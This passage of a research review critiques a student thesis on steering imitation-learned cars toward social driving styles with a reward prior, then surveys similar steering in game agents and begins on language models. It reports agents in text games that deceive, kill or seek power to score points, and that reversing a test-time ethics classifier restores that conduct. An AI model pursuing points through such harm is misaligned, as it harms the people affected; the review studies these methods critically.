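Koev tested the prior at three simulated crossings: the five-by-five grid, a seven-by-seven grid with random traffic, and an intersection in Highway-Env, an open-source driving simulator. At each crossing, the demonstrators were three experts with target rewards at 0° (egoistic), 45° (prosocial) and 90° (altruistic). Koev combined equal parts of their recordings into one data set and trained four cars on all of it. The plain car used IQ-Learn without a prior, and the 0°, 45° and 90° cars used the prior with those targets.

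### The two grids

In the five-by-five grid, all four cars got across. The 0° car drove straight through and made the other vehicle wait. The 45° car waited for one step, let the other vehicle pass and followed it. The 90° car waited for four steps. The same recordings therefore produced three different driving styles. But the plain car also waited for four steps, so the prior made no visible difference at 90°.

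If the experts drove as the three regularised cars did, their recordings could explain the plain car's caution. On the first step, two of the three experts wait. On the second, only the prosocial and altruistic experts are still at the start, and one leaves while the other waits. After that, only the altruistic expert is there, still waiting. A learner that copies the recordings step by step can easily end up driving like the most hesitant expert.

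This grid is a weak test of altruism because the other vehicle needs the car to wait only once. The 90° car's other three waits delay it without helping anyone. If each vehicle's score is counted until it arrives, going first and waiting once are tied at 45°, since one vehicle scores 6 and the other 5 either way. The thesis does not specify when an episode ends, so the 45° car may yield because of that detail or because of how the program breaks ties.

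The seven-by-seven grid is harder. The learning car can stop or move one or two cells per step, and it has 25 steps to get across. The cross-traffic has right of way. Up to two other vehicles are present at once, and whenever the second is absent, it has a 30 per cent chance of appearing at each step. The grid has 12,096 states, which is still few enough to compute the experts' best policies exactly. However, Koev computed them for a version without randomness, so they may not be quite optimal in the traffic the experts faced.

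| Car | Behaviour in the seven-by-seven grid | Recovered angle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Stops before the crossing and never enters it | 152° |
| 0° | Drives through at full speed and never yields | −42° |
| 45° | Stops when traffic is one cell away, and sometimes crosses when it is three or more cells away | 39° |
| 90° | Same as the plain car | 152° |

The 45° car's behavior is the best evidence in the thesis that the prior can select a social style. The car adjusts to the traffic, as courtesy at a crossing requires, whereas the plain car stops even when the road is empty. But Koev gives no arrival or collision rates for the 45° car, so it is unclear how well it drives.

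Koev says the plain car failed to cross because IQ-Learn locks at random onto one of the conflicting styles. Yet the plain car was cautious at all three crossings, which looks more like a bias in the data than chance. A driver who waits records a stop at every step. If one expert waits at the line for 20 steps and another drives straight on, the recordings from that spot contain 20 stops and one go, so a car that always takes the most common action there will never cross.

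### How large does λ have to be?

Koev tried 13 values of the prior scale λ, from 0 to 5, but only in the seven-by-seven grid and only with the 0° target. Up to 0.5, the car behaved much like the plain car. At 0.7 its behaviour began to change, slowly and with large differences between runs. From 1.0 up, it reliably learned to drive through, and its success rate rose from below 40 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Values above 1.5 did not make it learn faster.

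Koev's added term strengthens IQ-Learn's pull on rewards towards zero even when λ is tiny, so a regularised car could differ from the plain car for reasons unrelated to the target reward. In the sweep, however, the cars with λ between 0.1 and 0.5 had the full extra pull and still behaved like the plain car. The change at λ = 1.0 must therefore come from the target reward, at least in this grid.

The sudden jump is also unsurprising if the car always takes the action with the highest value. Increasing λ steadily narrows the gap in value between waiting and crossing, but the car's behaviour changes only when crossing becomes more valuable than waiting. A car that sampled its actions would probably change more gradually.

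Koev concludes that a designer needs only a coarse search, to check that λ is large enough. Testing at 0° cannot show whether λ can be too large, because a very strong prior turns the method into ordinary reinforcement learning on R, which at 0° produces the driver the designer wanted. At 90°, a very strong prior may produce a car that never crosses. At 45°, a strong prior might override useful habits in the recordings or do no harm, but the sweep does not cover this case. The thesis also omits the value of λ used for its main results, so readers can't tell how far it was above the threshold.

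### The intersection

The Highway-Env intersection replaces the grid's cells with continuous positions and speeds. Each run starts with five vehicles, and more arrive at random. The other drivers differ in their preferred speeds, gaps and braking. The learning car observes up to ten vehicles, including itself, as a list of 70 numbers. Once a second it chooses a target speed of 0, 4.5 or 9 metres per second, and the simulator steers. A run lasts at most 20 seconds.

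The state space is too large for an exact solution, so Koev trained each expert for five million steps with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that learns the value of each action by trial and error. The table gives the results for the experts and the learners. Arrivals, collisions and timeouts are percentages of runs, and the spreads are standard deviations over five seeds.

| Driver | Arrives | Collides | Times out | Speed (km/h) | Time stopped (%) |
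|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 23.6 ± 1.4 | 18.0 ± 2.6 | 58.4 ± 2.0 | 10.2 ± 0.4 | 51.5 ± 1.0 |
| 0° car | 55 ± 3.3 | 29 ± 4.0 | 16 ± 2.3 | 20 ± 0.6 | 21 ± 1.6 |
| Egoistic expert | 70 ± 5.3 | 29 ± 5.4 | 1 ± 0.4 | 28 ± 0.3 | 2 ± 0.3 |
| 45° car | 46 ± 1.7 | 23 ± 2.5 | 32 ± 1.7 | 16 ± 0.3 | 33 ± 1.3 |
| Prosocial expert | 54 ± 2.7 | 25 ± 1.5 | 21 ± 3.9 | 16 ± 0.2 | 33 ± 0.6 |
| 90° car | 1 ± 1.2 | 11 ± 1.7 | 88 ± 1.9 | 3.8 ± 0.3 | 71 ± 1.8 |
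| Altruistic expert | 0 ± 0.0 | 29 ± 3.1 | 71 ± 3.1 | 5.8 ± 0.1 | 62 ± 1.0 |

The prior clearly influences how the cars drive. The three regularised cars learned from the same recordings, yet their speeds and stopping times differ by far more than the spreads and follow the same order as the experts'. The 45° car matches its expert's speed and share of time stopped, but the 0° car falls well short of its expert. Its speed, stopping time and arrival rate are all closer to the prosocial expert's than to its own expert's.

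The plain car is again more hesitant than the drivers it imitates. The three experts arrive in 41 per cent of runs on average and spend 32 per cent of their time stopped, while the plain car arrives in 24 per cent of runs and spends just over half its time stopped.

### Did the cars keep their skill?

The arrival rate measures competence here. Compared with the plain car, the prior more than doubled it at 0° and nearly doubled it at 45°. Collisions also rose, from 18 per cent of runs to 29 per cent at 0° and 23 per cent at 45°, because the cars with the prior tried to cross more often, while the plain car spent most runs waiting. The cars with the prior also succeeded in a larger share of their attempts. Among runs that ended before time ran out, the plain car crashed in 43 per cent, the 0° car in 35 per cent and the 45° car in 33 per cent.

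These shares also weaken the case for the 45° target. Koev considers it the most useful setting because the 45° car's collision rate is six percentage points lower than the 0° car's, while its arrival rate is nine points lower. But the two cars crashed in almost the same share of completed attempts, so the 45° car seems to be safer mainly because it enters the junction less often.

Koev argues that the regularised cars combine the chosen social style with driving skill from all the recordings, and cites the 45° car's collision rate as direct evidence. That rate is 23 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the prosocial expert. With these spreads, chance alone would produce a two-point gap about one time in six. Koev also calls the five seeds evaluation seeds, which suggests that they vary the test traffic but not the training. If so, the real uncertainty is larger, because training the same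 network twice can produce noticeably different drivers.

Koev explains the lower rate by saying that the 45° car picked up careful habits from the altruistic recordings, but the figures can be explained without any skill borrowed from another driver. The altruistic expert crashed in 29 per cent of its runs and never got across, so its recordings contain no example of a safe crossing. The 45° car also arrived less often than the prosocial expert, and among runs that ended before time ran out it crashed slightly more often, in 33 per cent compared with 32.

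A simpler explanation for the rise in arrivals is that the prior itself encourages the car to cross. The target reward at 0° is the own-task reward, which the car receives for progress, speed and arriving, and the target at 45° still includes all three. The cars could therefore have improved even if they learned nothing new from the recordings.

Only the 90° target leaves the own-task reward out of the prior, so it is the only case in which all the skill has to come from imitation. The 90° car arrived in 1 per cent of runs. This is not a fair test of imitation either, because the altruistic expert, which learned from the same reward directly, never arrived. The 90° car behaved as its target specified, and it failed to cross because of that target.

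The 90° car had the fewest collisions of any driver because it barely drove. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a game where a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Instructing language models to prioritize avoiding a collision over going first lowered the estimated collision risk, but the models also went first significantly less often than people did.

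### Experts that crash

A learner that matched the experts perfectly would still crash in at least a quarter of its runs. That is a low standard for a claim about preserving competence, and a crash rate near zero seems possible in a task of this kind. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a similar crossing, with five vehicles, no signals and the same 20-second limit. Its reference policy, computed by solving the problem rather than learned by trial and error, crosses without a collision from all 4,500 starting states in the test. The traffic there differs from Koev's, so the comparison is rough.

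The own-task reward may be partly at fault. It subtracts 2 points for a collision, 0.15 for each step spent waiting, and 0.5 for running out of time. If the waiting penalty applies at every decision, a car that stands still for all 20 decisions loses 3.5 points, more than it would lose by crashing at once. The egoistic expert earns about 7 points in an average run, which leaves it room to take risks.

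Changing the reward can make a large difference. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, a 2025 paper on crossings without signals, drivers trained with the simplest reward collided in 42.5 per cent of runs in light traffic and crossed successfully in 34.2 per cent. With the complete reward, they collided in 19.6 per cent and crossed successfully in 73.1 per cent. In the densest traffic, drivers trained with the complete reward still collided in 38.8 per cent of runs, so crash rates like those of Koev's experts are not unusual for learned drivers.

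The type of network may also have limited the results. Koev's learners and experts receive the vehicles as one flat list. *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic* (2019) tests an *attention* network, which learns which surrounding vehicles matter for the decision, at an intersection in the same simulator. The attention network learned both when to slow down and when to use a gap, while a network that received the scene as a grid went ahead only once the junction was completely clear. A network that judges gaps poorly may either drive into them too early or wait too long, which would make the conflict between courtesy and skill look worse than it is.

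The altruistic expert's crashes are harder to explain by its reward. Its social reward includes a large penalty for hitting a neighbour, and it could presumably avoid most collisions by stopping short of the junction. Its 29 per cent crash rate suggests that five million training steps did not produce a good policy even for the altruistic objective. The 90° car crashed in 11 per cent of runs, but that lower rate may only mean that it stayed stationary more reliably.

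### The recovered angle as an audit measure

Koev proposes that a regulator could check a car's social behaviour by comparing its target angle with its recovered angle, and that insurers could use the result to set premiums. At the intersection, cars with target angles of 0°, 45° and 90° had recovered angles of 0°, 30° and 131°. Koev describes the first as a perfect match and the second as close.

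The experts provide a way to check the measure, because each of them learned directly from the reward at its target angle. Their average returns give these angles:

| Target angle | Expert's recovered angle | Regularised car's recovered angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −16° | 0° |
| 45° | 8° | 30° |
| 90° | 90° | 131° |

An auditor who expected the two angles to agree would reject the prosocial expert, although it pursued the reward the designer specified. The 0° car would pass with a better score than the egoistic expert. It gets that score by driving more slowly and stopping more often, so it probably makes fewer neighbours brake than a fully egoistic driver would. A car with a target of 0° gives the social score no weight, but the score can still differ from zero.

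Koev's sweep over λ runs into this difficulty. It measures how long each run takes to come within 20° of the target, but the 0° cars settle at −42°, so Koev uses −42° as their target. If the target had stayed at 0°, none of the runs counted as successful for these cars would have qualified.

A car can also seem more prosocial just because it drives worse. If worse driving cut the prosocial expert's own-task return from 4.88 to 1.18, and nothing changed for anyone else, its recovered angle would rise from 8° to 30°. The 45° car has a recovered angle of 30° and arrives less often than the expert, so lost skill may account for part of the difference. Once the own-task return falls below zero, any positive social score gives an angle beyond 90°. The plain car in the seven-by-seven grid, which had no social target, reached 152° this way by standing still.

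The angle is also sensitive to chance when the social score is near zero. The prosocial expert's social return has a standard deviation of 6.75 from run to run. The average over 100 runs would have a standard error of about 0.68, and a shift of that size would change the angle from 8° to either 0° or 16°.

An auditor would learn more if the two returns were reported separately, alongside those of a driver trained directly on the target reward. Direct measures would also help, such as how often the car makes others brake, which is missing from Koev's results table. *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (2022) reports a "freezing rate" alongside collisions and successes, which helps show when a car has a good safety record but fails to cross. Another option is to infer how much weight a driver gives to others. *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards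 and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) does this with a method that allows for imperfect demonstrators, so a driver who wants to cross but does it badly would not automatically count as an altruist.

### The missing comparisons

Koev compares the regularised cars only with plain IQ-Learn and the experts, so the comparison doesn't show whether combining imitation with a prior works better than either one alone.

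One missing baseline is offline reinforcement learning on the same target reward, which learns the best policy it can from the recordings without imitating anyone. Koev's data already includes the own-task and social scores for every transition, so this baseline would need no extra information. The technique can work on intersection data. *Digital Twin-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections* (2025) combines it with behavioural cloning on InD, a data set of recorded intersection traffic, and the resulting policy reaches about 112 per cent of the average reward in the recordings. If offline reinforcement learning matched the 45° car, the imitation term would be contributing little.

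The paper also lacks a baseline that clones only the matching third of the recordings. A perfect copy of the prosocial expert would arrive in 54 per cent of runs and crash in 25 per cent, compared with 46 and 23 per cent for the 45° car. The prior's added complexity would be justified only if cloning from a third of the data lowered the arrival rate by more than those eight percentage points.

Finding the matching third of the recordings first should be fairly easy here. The experts average 28, 16 and 5.8 km/h, so sorting the recordings by speed alone might separate most of them. When Mone and colleagues grouped recordings of simulated robots by behaviour, a standard clustering method that was given the number of groups sorted the recordings perfectly in two of five tasks. It did worse in the other three, where the behaviours overlapped more. A prior would be more valuable for data like that,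 where the matching recordings can't be cleanly separated.

Koev also aimed to steer the recovered reward, but measured only the resulting behaviour. Koev knew the experts' true rewards and could have compared the recovered rewards with them, as Mone and colleagues do using the EPIC distance. This distance ignores differences such as potential-based shaping and runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. Mone and colleagues' best distances are between 0.34 and 0.58 in four of the tasks, so even a method that imitates well can recover a reward noticeably different from the true one.

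The experiments also tested the prior under very favourable conditions. The experts learned from the same R that the prior uses, so for every target, a third of the data shows how to pursue it. A designer with human recordings would have a social score that only approximates what considerate drivers care about. Koev tested no angle between those of the experts, such as 20° or 60°, and reports no mixture in which the desired style is rare. The experiments therefore show that the method can steer a car towards each of three styles in the data, but not that intermediate angles produce intermediate styles or that the method can create a style that no demonstrator has.

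Koev calls the lack of human data the biggest limitation and explains that recordings of real traffic don't reveal drivers' social intentions. But people can drive in this simulator, Highway-Env. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports tests in which human experts controlled a car's acceleration and steering there, including during an unprotected left turn at an intersection.

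A game with points can also put both players' outcomes on a common scale. Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people, who controlled either a pedestrian or a vehicle and tried to cross first. Players lost points for changing speed, gained 50 for going first and were penalised heavily for a collision. In the best encounters, the two players' social angles quickly summed to about 90°, because one claimed priority and the other yielded. The sum stayed below 90° in encounters that ended in a collision and was above 90° when both players held back.

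If this pattern carries over to traffic between cars, the right angle for a car depends on the other driver's angle. A car set to 45° would suit a driver who is also near 45°, but if the other driver is already giving way at 80°, the car should take its turn. Koev fixes the angle before training and acknowledges that it cannot adapt.

The most important untried safety test involves malicious demonstrators. Koev planned an experiment to mix a few hostile recordings into a mostly safe data set, but ran out of time. The egoistic expert doesn't test this, because it makes others brake only as a side effect of crossing the junction. A driver who parks in the junction to block it could earn a good social score, since Koev's signal rewards a car for standing still near traffic.

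These results come from a single student project that finished in May 2026. Koev does not appear to have released code or a later version since then, and no other group is known to have repeated the experiments.

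## Can game-playing and interactive agents be steered without losing skill?

Koev's cars and experts crash too often at the intersection for us to measure how much courtesy would reduce a good driver's performance. Games are better suited to measuring this because they already have scores for skill, and researchers have been adding social preferences to game-playing agents for years. Their methods range from penalizing single actions to modeling how agents respond to one another.

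### Penalising harmful actions

The simplest method corrects the agent's choices without changing its reward. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested it in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* on 25 text adventures from the 1980s. They annotated the source code of every game, more than 400,000 lines in total, to give each harmful action a severity rating from 1 to 3. On the routes that expert players take, 17 per cent of the actions that earn points are immoral, so an agent that pursues only points has some incentive to do harm.

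Hendrycks and colleagues' agent uses a small language model to propose actions and Q-learning to choose among them. A second language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, scores how immoral each proposed action is. If the score passes a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the action's Q-value, which in effect bans it. The researchers describe this as a prior on the Q-values.

| Agent | Harm to others per episode | Share of game completed |
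|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Trained on points alone | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| With the learned moral penalty | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| With a penalty based on the true annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The learned penalty cuts harm by 39 per cent with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64 per cent, which its own averages do not support.) Just over half of the reduction comes from two of the 25 games, and in one of those the agent never scored above zero.

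These are early results from weak players, and the table suggests why the penalty reduced progress so little. An agent that acts at random does nearly as much harm as the trained one, so most of the trained agent's harm earned it no points. The human expert does far less harm per percentage point of progress but cannot finish the games without doing some. A player good enough to reach the parts that require harm would have to choose between scoring points and avoiding harm, but this agent rarely got that far.

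The results also depend on how the penalty is applied. When Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted an amount proportional to the moral score, without a threshold, the agent did more harm (2.42) and completed less of the game (3.08 per cent). The moral model is noisy, with 63 per cent accuracy on a hard set of test questions, and without a threshold its errors shift the value of every action, including harmless ones. They also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. Using the true annotations, this left harm at 1.26, ten times as much as the penalty on Q-values did, probably because the points an action leads to can outweigh a modest deduction. An advantage of penalising the reward is that the penalty can depend on what an action turned out to cause, whereas the moral model's score depends only on the action's wording.

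In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 text games with labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other behaviour. They also trained agents with an "artificial conscience", which lowers the Q-values of harmful actions throughout training. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, asked whether a designer could get the same effect without retraining. Their method mixes two sets of action probabilities at the moment of choice:

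π(a) = (1 − h) · P_points(a) + h · P_ethics(a)

P_points comes from an agent trained only to score points, and P_ethics comes from a classifier that favours actions without a chosen harmful attribute, such as killing. The weight h runs from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over ten test games. Points are a percentage of those available, and the other two columns are scaled so that a random player scores 100.

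| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Mixed at test time, h = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier alone, h = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Here the agent trained on points does much more harm than a random player, so harm does help it score. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the conscience added during training, but it does so only in reducing violations, not in preserving skill. The training-time conscience removes about nine tenths of the agent's violations above the random player's level and keeps about nine tenths of its lead in points. Their method, mixing at h = 0.5, removes all the excess violations but keeps only a fifth of the lead.

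Much of that loss comes from averaging probabilities. Suppose the trained agent picks a good move 90 per cent of the time and each of two pointless moves 5 per cent of the time, and none of the three is harmful. A classifier that rates them equally gives each a third, so an even mixture picks the good move only 62 per cent of the time. Averaging also does too little to prevent harmful acts. An agent that would kill 98 per cent of the time would still do so 49 per cent of the time even if the classifier gave killing a probability of zero. Multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling would avoid both faults. The good move would keep its 90 per cent, and a very low rating from the classifier could make killing very unlikely.

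The comparison is not quite even because the training-time conscience acts against all kinds of harm at once, while each test-time agent targets one. The test-time method can reduce its target harm more. An agent steered fully against killing kills half as often as the random player, while the agent with the training-time conscience kills about as often as the random player. But agents steered against killing or physical harm tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the alternative in these games is often a milder offence.

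The test-time method is attractive mainly because it lets a designer change the target without modifying the trained agent, but anyone else with access to the mixing step can change the target too. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the classifiers on agents with a trained conscience, deception and killing rose almost to the levels of the agent trained on points alone.

### Separate values for self and others

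An action can also help or hurt others through its later effects, which a classifier that reads one scene cannot judge. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, therefore give each agent two learned value functions. Q_self predicts the agent's own future reward, and Q_social predicts what its action contributes to the welfare of the whole group. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

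(1 − w) · Q_self + w · Q_social

where w is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for a fully social one. If welfare is the sum of everyone's rewards, this is mathematically the same as training on a weighted mixture of rewards, which is how Koev builds R. The reason to keep the two apart is practical. When five agents share a reward, none of them can easily tell which part of it resulted from its own action, and there are established algorithms for working this out that apply only to the social part.

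Their smallest test extends the prisoner's dilemma. Two players earn 10 each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 15 and the other player gets nothing. One player also has a third option, which gives the other player 21 and itself nothing. With welfare as the sum of the two payoffs, the formula favours cooperating once w passes 0.5 and sacrificing oneself once w passes about 0.91. The trained agents switched slightly earlier, at 0.4 and 0.9. A fully social agent gives up its own 10 because doing so raises total welfare from 20 to 21.

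Koev's altruistic car makes a similar sacrifice by never crossing. Ivanov and colleagues had warned that a fully cooperative car would wait at a crossroads indefinitely if that shortened the average journey. They see some selfishness as a source of fairness.

In Eldorado, a larger game, two agents need food and water to survive for 1,000 steps and can steal from each other by attacking. Selfish agents learned to find supplies but kept fighting, and survived for about 800 steps on average. In one version of the algorithm, fully social agents lived longer on average, but one agent took nearly everything. Reducing w to 0.5 gave the best result, and both agents survived. Replacing the sum of the agents' values with the smaller of the two values also worked.

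The effect of that second remedy depends on whether the program takes the minimum of the rewards at each step or of their totals over time. Suppose two drivers alternate at a crossing, and at each step the one who goes earns 1 while the other earns 0. The minimum is 0 at every step, so a step-by-step measure of fairness gives turn-taking no credit, although both drivers end up with the same total. Ivanov and colleagues instead take the minimum of the predicted totals, which rewards taking turns.

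Whether the two-part method helps depends on the game. Agents trained directly on mixed rewards did badly in Eldorado because the game penalizes agents for dying. Each agent shared the other's penalty only while it was alive, so both learned to die first. But in Harvest, where five agents pick apples that grow back faster if more are left nearby, training directly on mixed rewards beat the two-part method. Selfish agents picked about 200 apples per episode before the supply ran out, while fully social agents with separate value functions picked more than 800.

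Steering made these agents more successful, partly because the experiments define success as the group's total harvest, which is also what the social value predicts. A larger harvest therefore shows that the steering worked, but not how it affected any individual agent's skill.

### Norms from recordings, skill from a reward

Koev writes the social reward by hand and takes driving skill from the recordings. In *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022), the designer instead writes a reward for the task, and the program learns social norms from demonstrations. This suits tasks such as delivering packages, where success is easy to score but considerate behaviour is hard to define.

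MORAL first runs inverse reinforcement learning separately on each demonstrator's recordings, which produces one reward per demonstrator. It then learns how to weight these rewards against one another and against the task reward by showing an expert pairs of the agent's own attempts and asking which is better. It starts with all non-negative weights up to a fixed size equally likely, selects pairs for which either answer would rule out many possible weights, and updates the weights after each reply while the agent keeps training. The rewards have no common unit, which is a serious problem for a hand-set social angle but matters less when the weights are learned from comparisons.

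For given weights w_i, Peschl and colleagues show that the agent maximises the task reward minus

Σ w_i · KL(π ‖ p_i)

where p_i is the distribution of whole journeys implied by demonstrator i's learned reward. The recordings act as a prior on social behaviour, and the expert's answers set the strength of each demonstrator's influence.

In the first test, an agent in a burning room can operate a fire extinguisher or escort six lost people to safety, but only the extinguisher earns task reward. The program learned to value rescue by using 50 simulated demonstrations, and the simulated expert always preferred saving more people. After 25 questions, the agent saved an average of 5.76 of the six people and still spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. An agent that learned everything from comparisons, with no demonstrations or task reward, needed 1,000 questions to save 5.62 people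 and spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. The second agent started with less information, but the result shows that a ready-made task reward can preserve skill while a few questions are enough to settle the social trade-off.

In the second test, an agent had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles in a room that also contained fragile vases. The two demonstrators conflicted, with one helping people and the other cleaning, but both avoided the vases. By varying the simulated expert's answers, Peschl and colleagues obtained agents that matched nearly every requested balance between delivering, helping and cleaning. The agents also learned to avoid the vases, although nobody asked about them. However, they broke more vases as the weight on deliveries rose, because the delivery reward doesn't account for breakages.

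When the expert maliciously preferred attempts that broke more vases, an agent trained on the two demonstrators' rewards alone still learned to break fewer. Both learned rewards favour intact vases, so no non-negative weighting of the two can favour breaking vases. Koev's prior has no such safeguard, since a designer can write any R. Unlike Koev's learner, however, MORAL needs each recording labelled with the demonstrator it came from. All of MORAL's demonstrators and experts were programs. When a tenth of the experts' answers were random, the agents matched the requested balance much less closely.

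### Human play as the prior

Some researchers have used a policy that imitates people as the prior and made the agent more skilled through planning or practice. The agent maximises its game score minus β times its KL divergence from that prior. Developers use the same kind of objective for language models.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea while an agent plans its next move. In chess and Go, the agent uses a standard tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and already contains a similar penalty. At suitable settings, search made the agent both stronger and better at predicting human moves. It raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent for professional Go games. With some settings, the agent won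 more than 85 per cent of games against the imitation policy alone.

The likely explanation is that people look ahead and a network trained to copy their moves is bad at doing so. Its mistakes make it both weaker than the players it imitates and less like them, so correcting those mistakes improves both its play and its predictions. Prediction improved most for strong players, who presumably plan more deeply, and by only 0.2 points for players rated around 1100. When the human policy had too little weight, predictions were worse than with imitation alone.

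Compatibility with people hardly matters in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but it matters a great deal in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players reveal their orders simultaneously and need others' support to make progress. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they must infer from moves who is willing to cooperate. With β at 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' agent predicted human orders as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With β at 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent higher and predicted people better than planning without any penalty did.

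*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the penalty from planning to self-play training, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. The paper's agent, Diplodocus, models other players as differing in how closely they follow ordinary human play, by sampling β from a range of values. It uses a small β for its own moves. It therefore predicts human behaviour from others and plays a strong response to it.

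The test was a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, none of whom knew which player was the program. An average player would score 14 per cent. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27 and 26 per cent, with a standard error of 4 points. BRBot, trained to respond as well as possible to the imitation policy, scored 23 per cent. DORA, trained by self-play with no human data, scored 13 per cent and ranked 32nd of 43, although the same method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. Three expert players judged the programs' games without knowing which program was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus both as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

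The tournament was too small to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot, but the gap to DORA is much larger than the statistical error. Starting self-play from the imitation policy was not enough to close that gap, because without the penalty the agent drifted away from human play as training went on. An agent that stops following human conventions becomes less skilled in a game that depends on other people's cooperation.

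But a prior towards human play favours whatever people usually do, which in Diplomacy includes breaking alliances, so it does not favour kindness in particular. The method makes an agent compatible with human players, but it would not settle whether the agent should push ahead or yield at a crossing.

In driving, the human prior slightly reduced performance. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) compares PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a version regularised towards human driving data. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten random seeds on 50 traffic scenarios.

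| Outcome | PPO | Human-regularised PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches its goal | 93.6 ± 0.7% | 91.1 ± 2.7% |
| Collides | 3.3 ± 1.0% | 5.0 ± 1.6% |
| Leaves the road | 3.5 ± 0.8% | 5.1 ± 1.6% |

Chance does not easily explain differences this large. Arrivals fall modestly, but collisions rise by half. These figures measure only skill, so they do not show how much the cars gained in compatibility with people. The results may differ from those in Diplomacy because a car trained among copies of itself gains little from following human conventions, whereas a Diplomacy player who meets six people gains a lot.

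### Learning to interact as a second step

All of these methods combine skill and social behaviour in a single choice rule or objective. *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games* (Sun and Murphey, 2025) instead divides the learning into two steps. The program first uses ordinary imitation to learn how each agent moves individually. It then solves an *inverse game*, inferring from the agents' joint behaviour how they take account of one another. At a crossing, the first step would cover steering and braking, and the second who gives way to whom.

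Koev's method trains one network on imitation and the prior at the same time, whereas Sun and Murphey's method has two steps. A designer could in principle keep the first step and replace the second. Sun and Murphey do not attempt this because they aim to reproduce the demonstrators' interaction rather than to choose a different one.

The evidence is preliminary and comes only from simulation. In a task where five agents find their way around one another, 50 demonstrations were enough for the method to perform comparably to the true interactive policy, and significantly better than policies that ignore interaction. It is unclear how far individual and interactive behaviour can be separated in traffic, where a driver's speed on approach already depends on the other cars.

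### Skill where the social term has no bearing

A designer might accept slower crossings in exchange for courtesy, but not a car that also drives badly on an empty road. Most of these experiments did not measure skill in situations where the social term should have no effect, so they could not detect that kind of damage.

Hendrycks et al. and Mujtaba et al. scored skill separately from conduct, but over whole games, so a lost point could come from a theft that the agent rightly declined or from a blunder in a harmless scene. Their annotations would let them separate the two by counting the points available in scenes where every option is harmless. Jacob et al. and Bakhtin et al. also measured strength only in the games where the penalty applied.

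Two results come closer to showing whether steering reduces skill. In MORAL, the agent's habit of avoiding vases weakened as the delivery reward gained weight, although the expert's answers didn't cover vases. However, the demonstrators taught the agent to avoid vases, so this is a test of side effects more than of skill. The better example is that human-regularised cars left the road about one and a half times as often as unregularised ones, even though staying on the road involves no courtesy to anyone. The human prior applies to every action, so it can alter basic car control along with social behaviour.

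Koev could run a similar test by removing the other vehicles from the intersection. The social reward would then be zero at every step, and a car that yields only to benefit others should drive straight across. If the 90° car still waited at the line, it would have learned to stand still rather than to give way.

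## What happens when social dispositions are trained into language models?

The equivalent of the empty-road test is easy to run on language models, because most questions people ask them have nothing to do with how to treat anyone. If training a model to be kind also makes it worse at arithmetic, an ordinary benchmark will show the loss.

The comparison with driving starts at *pretraining*, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. This is behavioural cloning in which the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the demonstrators are everyone who wrote the text, kind or cruel. Later training, called *fine-tuning*, makes the model write more like some of these people than others.

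Text gives more evidence of its author's disposition than a single crossing gives of a driver's. If the first paragraph is rude, the second is likely to be rude too, so a model that predicts text well has to distinguish between dispositions instead of averaging them. Fine-tuning may then only need to change which disposition the model shows by default.

The comparison with Koev's method is looser for language models, because designers rarely write a reward with one term for the model's own task and another for social preferences. They therefore have no such reward to regularise and no social angle to set. Instead, they usually supply example answers, label text, or change the network's internal activity. The closest match is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the pretrained model takes the place of the demonstrators.

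### Preferences during pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds a preference to the imitation stage itself. The models were very small for the time, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text. An automatic classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, meaning rude or threatening language, and the researchers compared several ways of using the scores. Two other experiments penalised leaks of personal information and badly formatted Python code.

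Three of the methods bear directly on choices that Koev faced:

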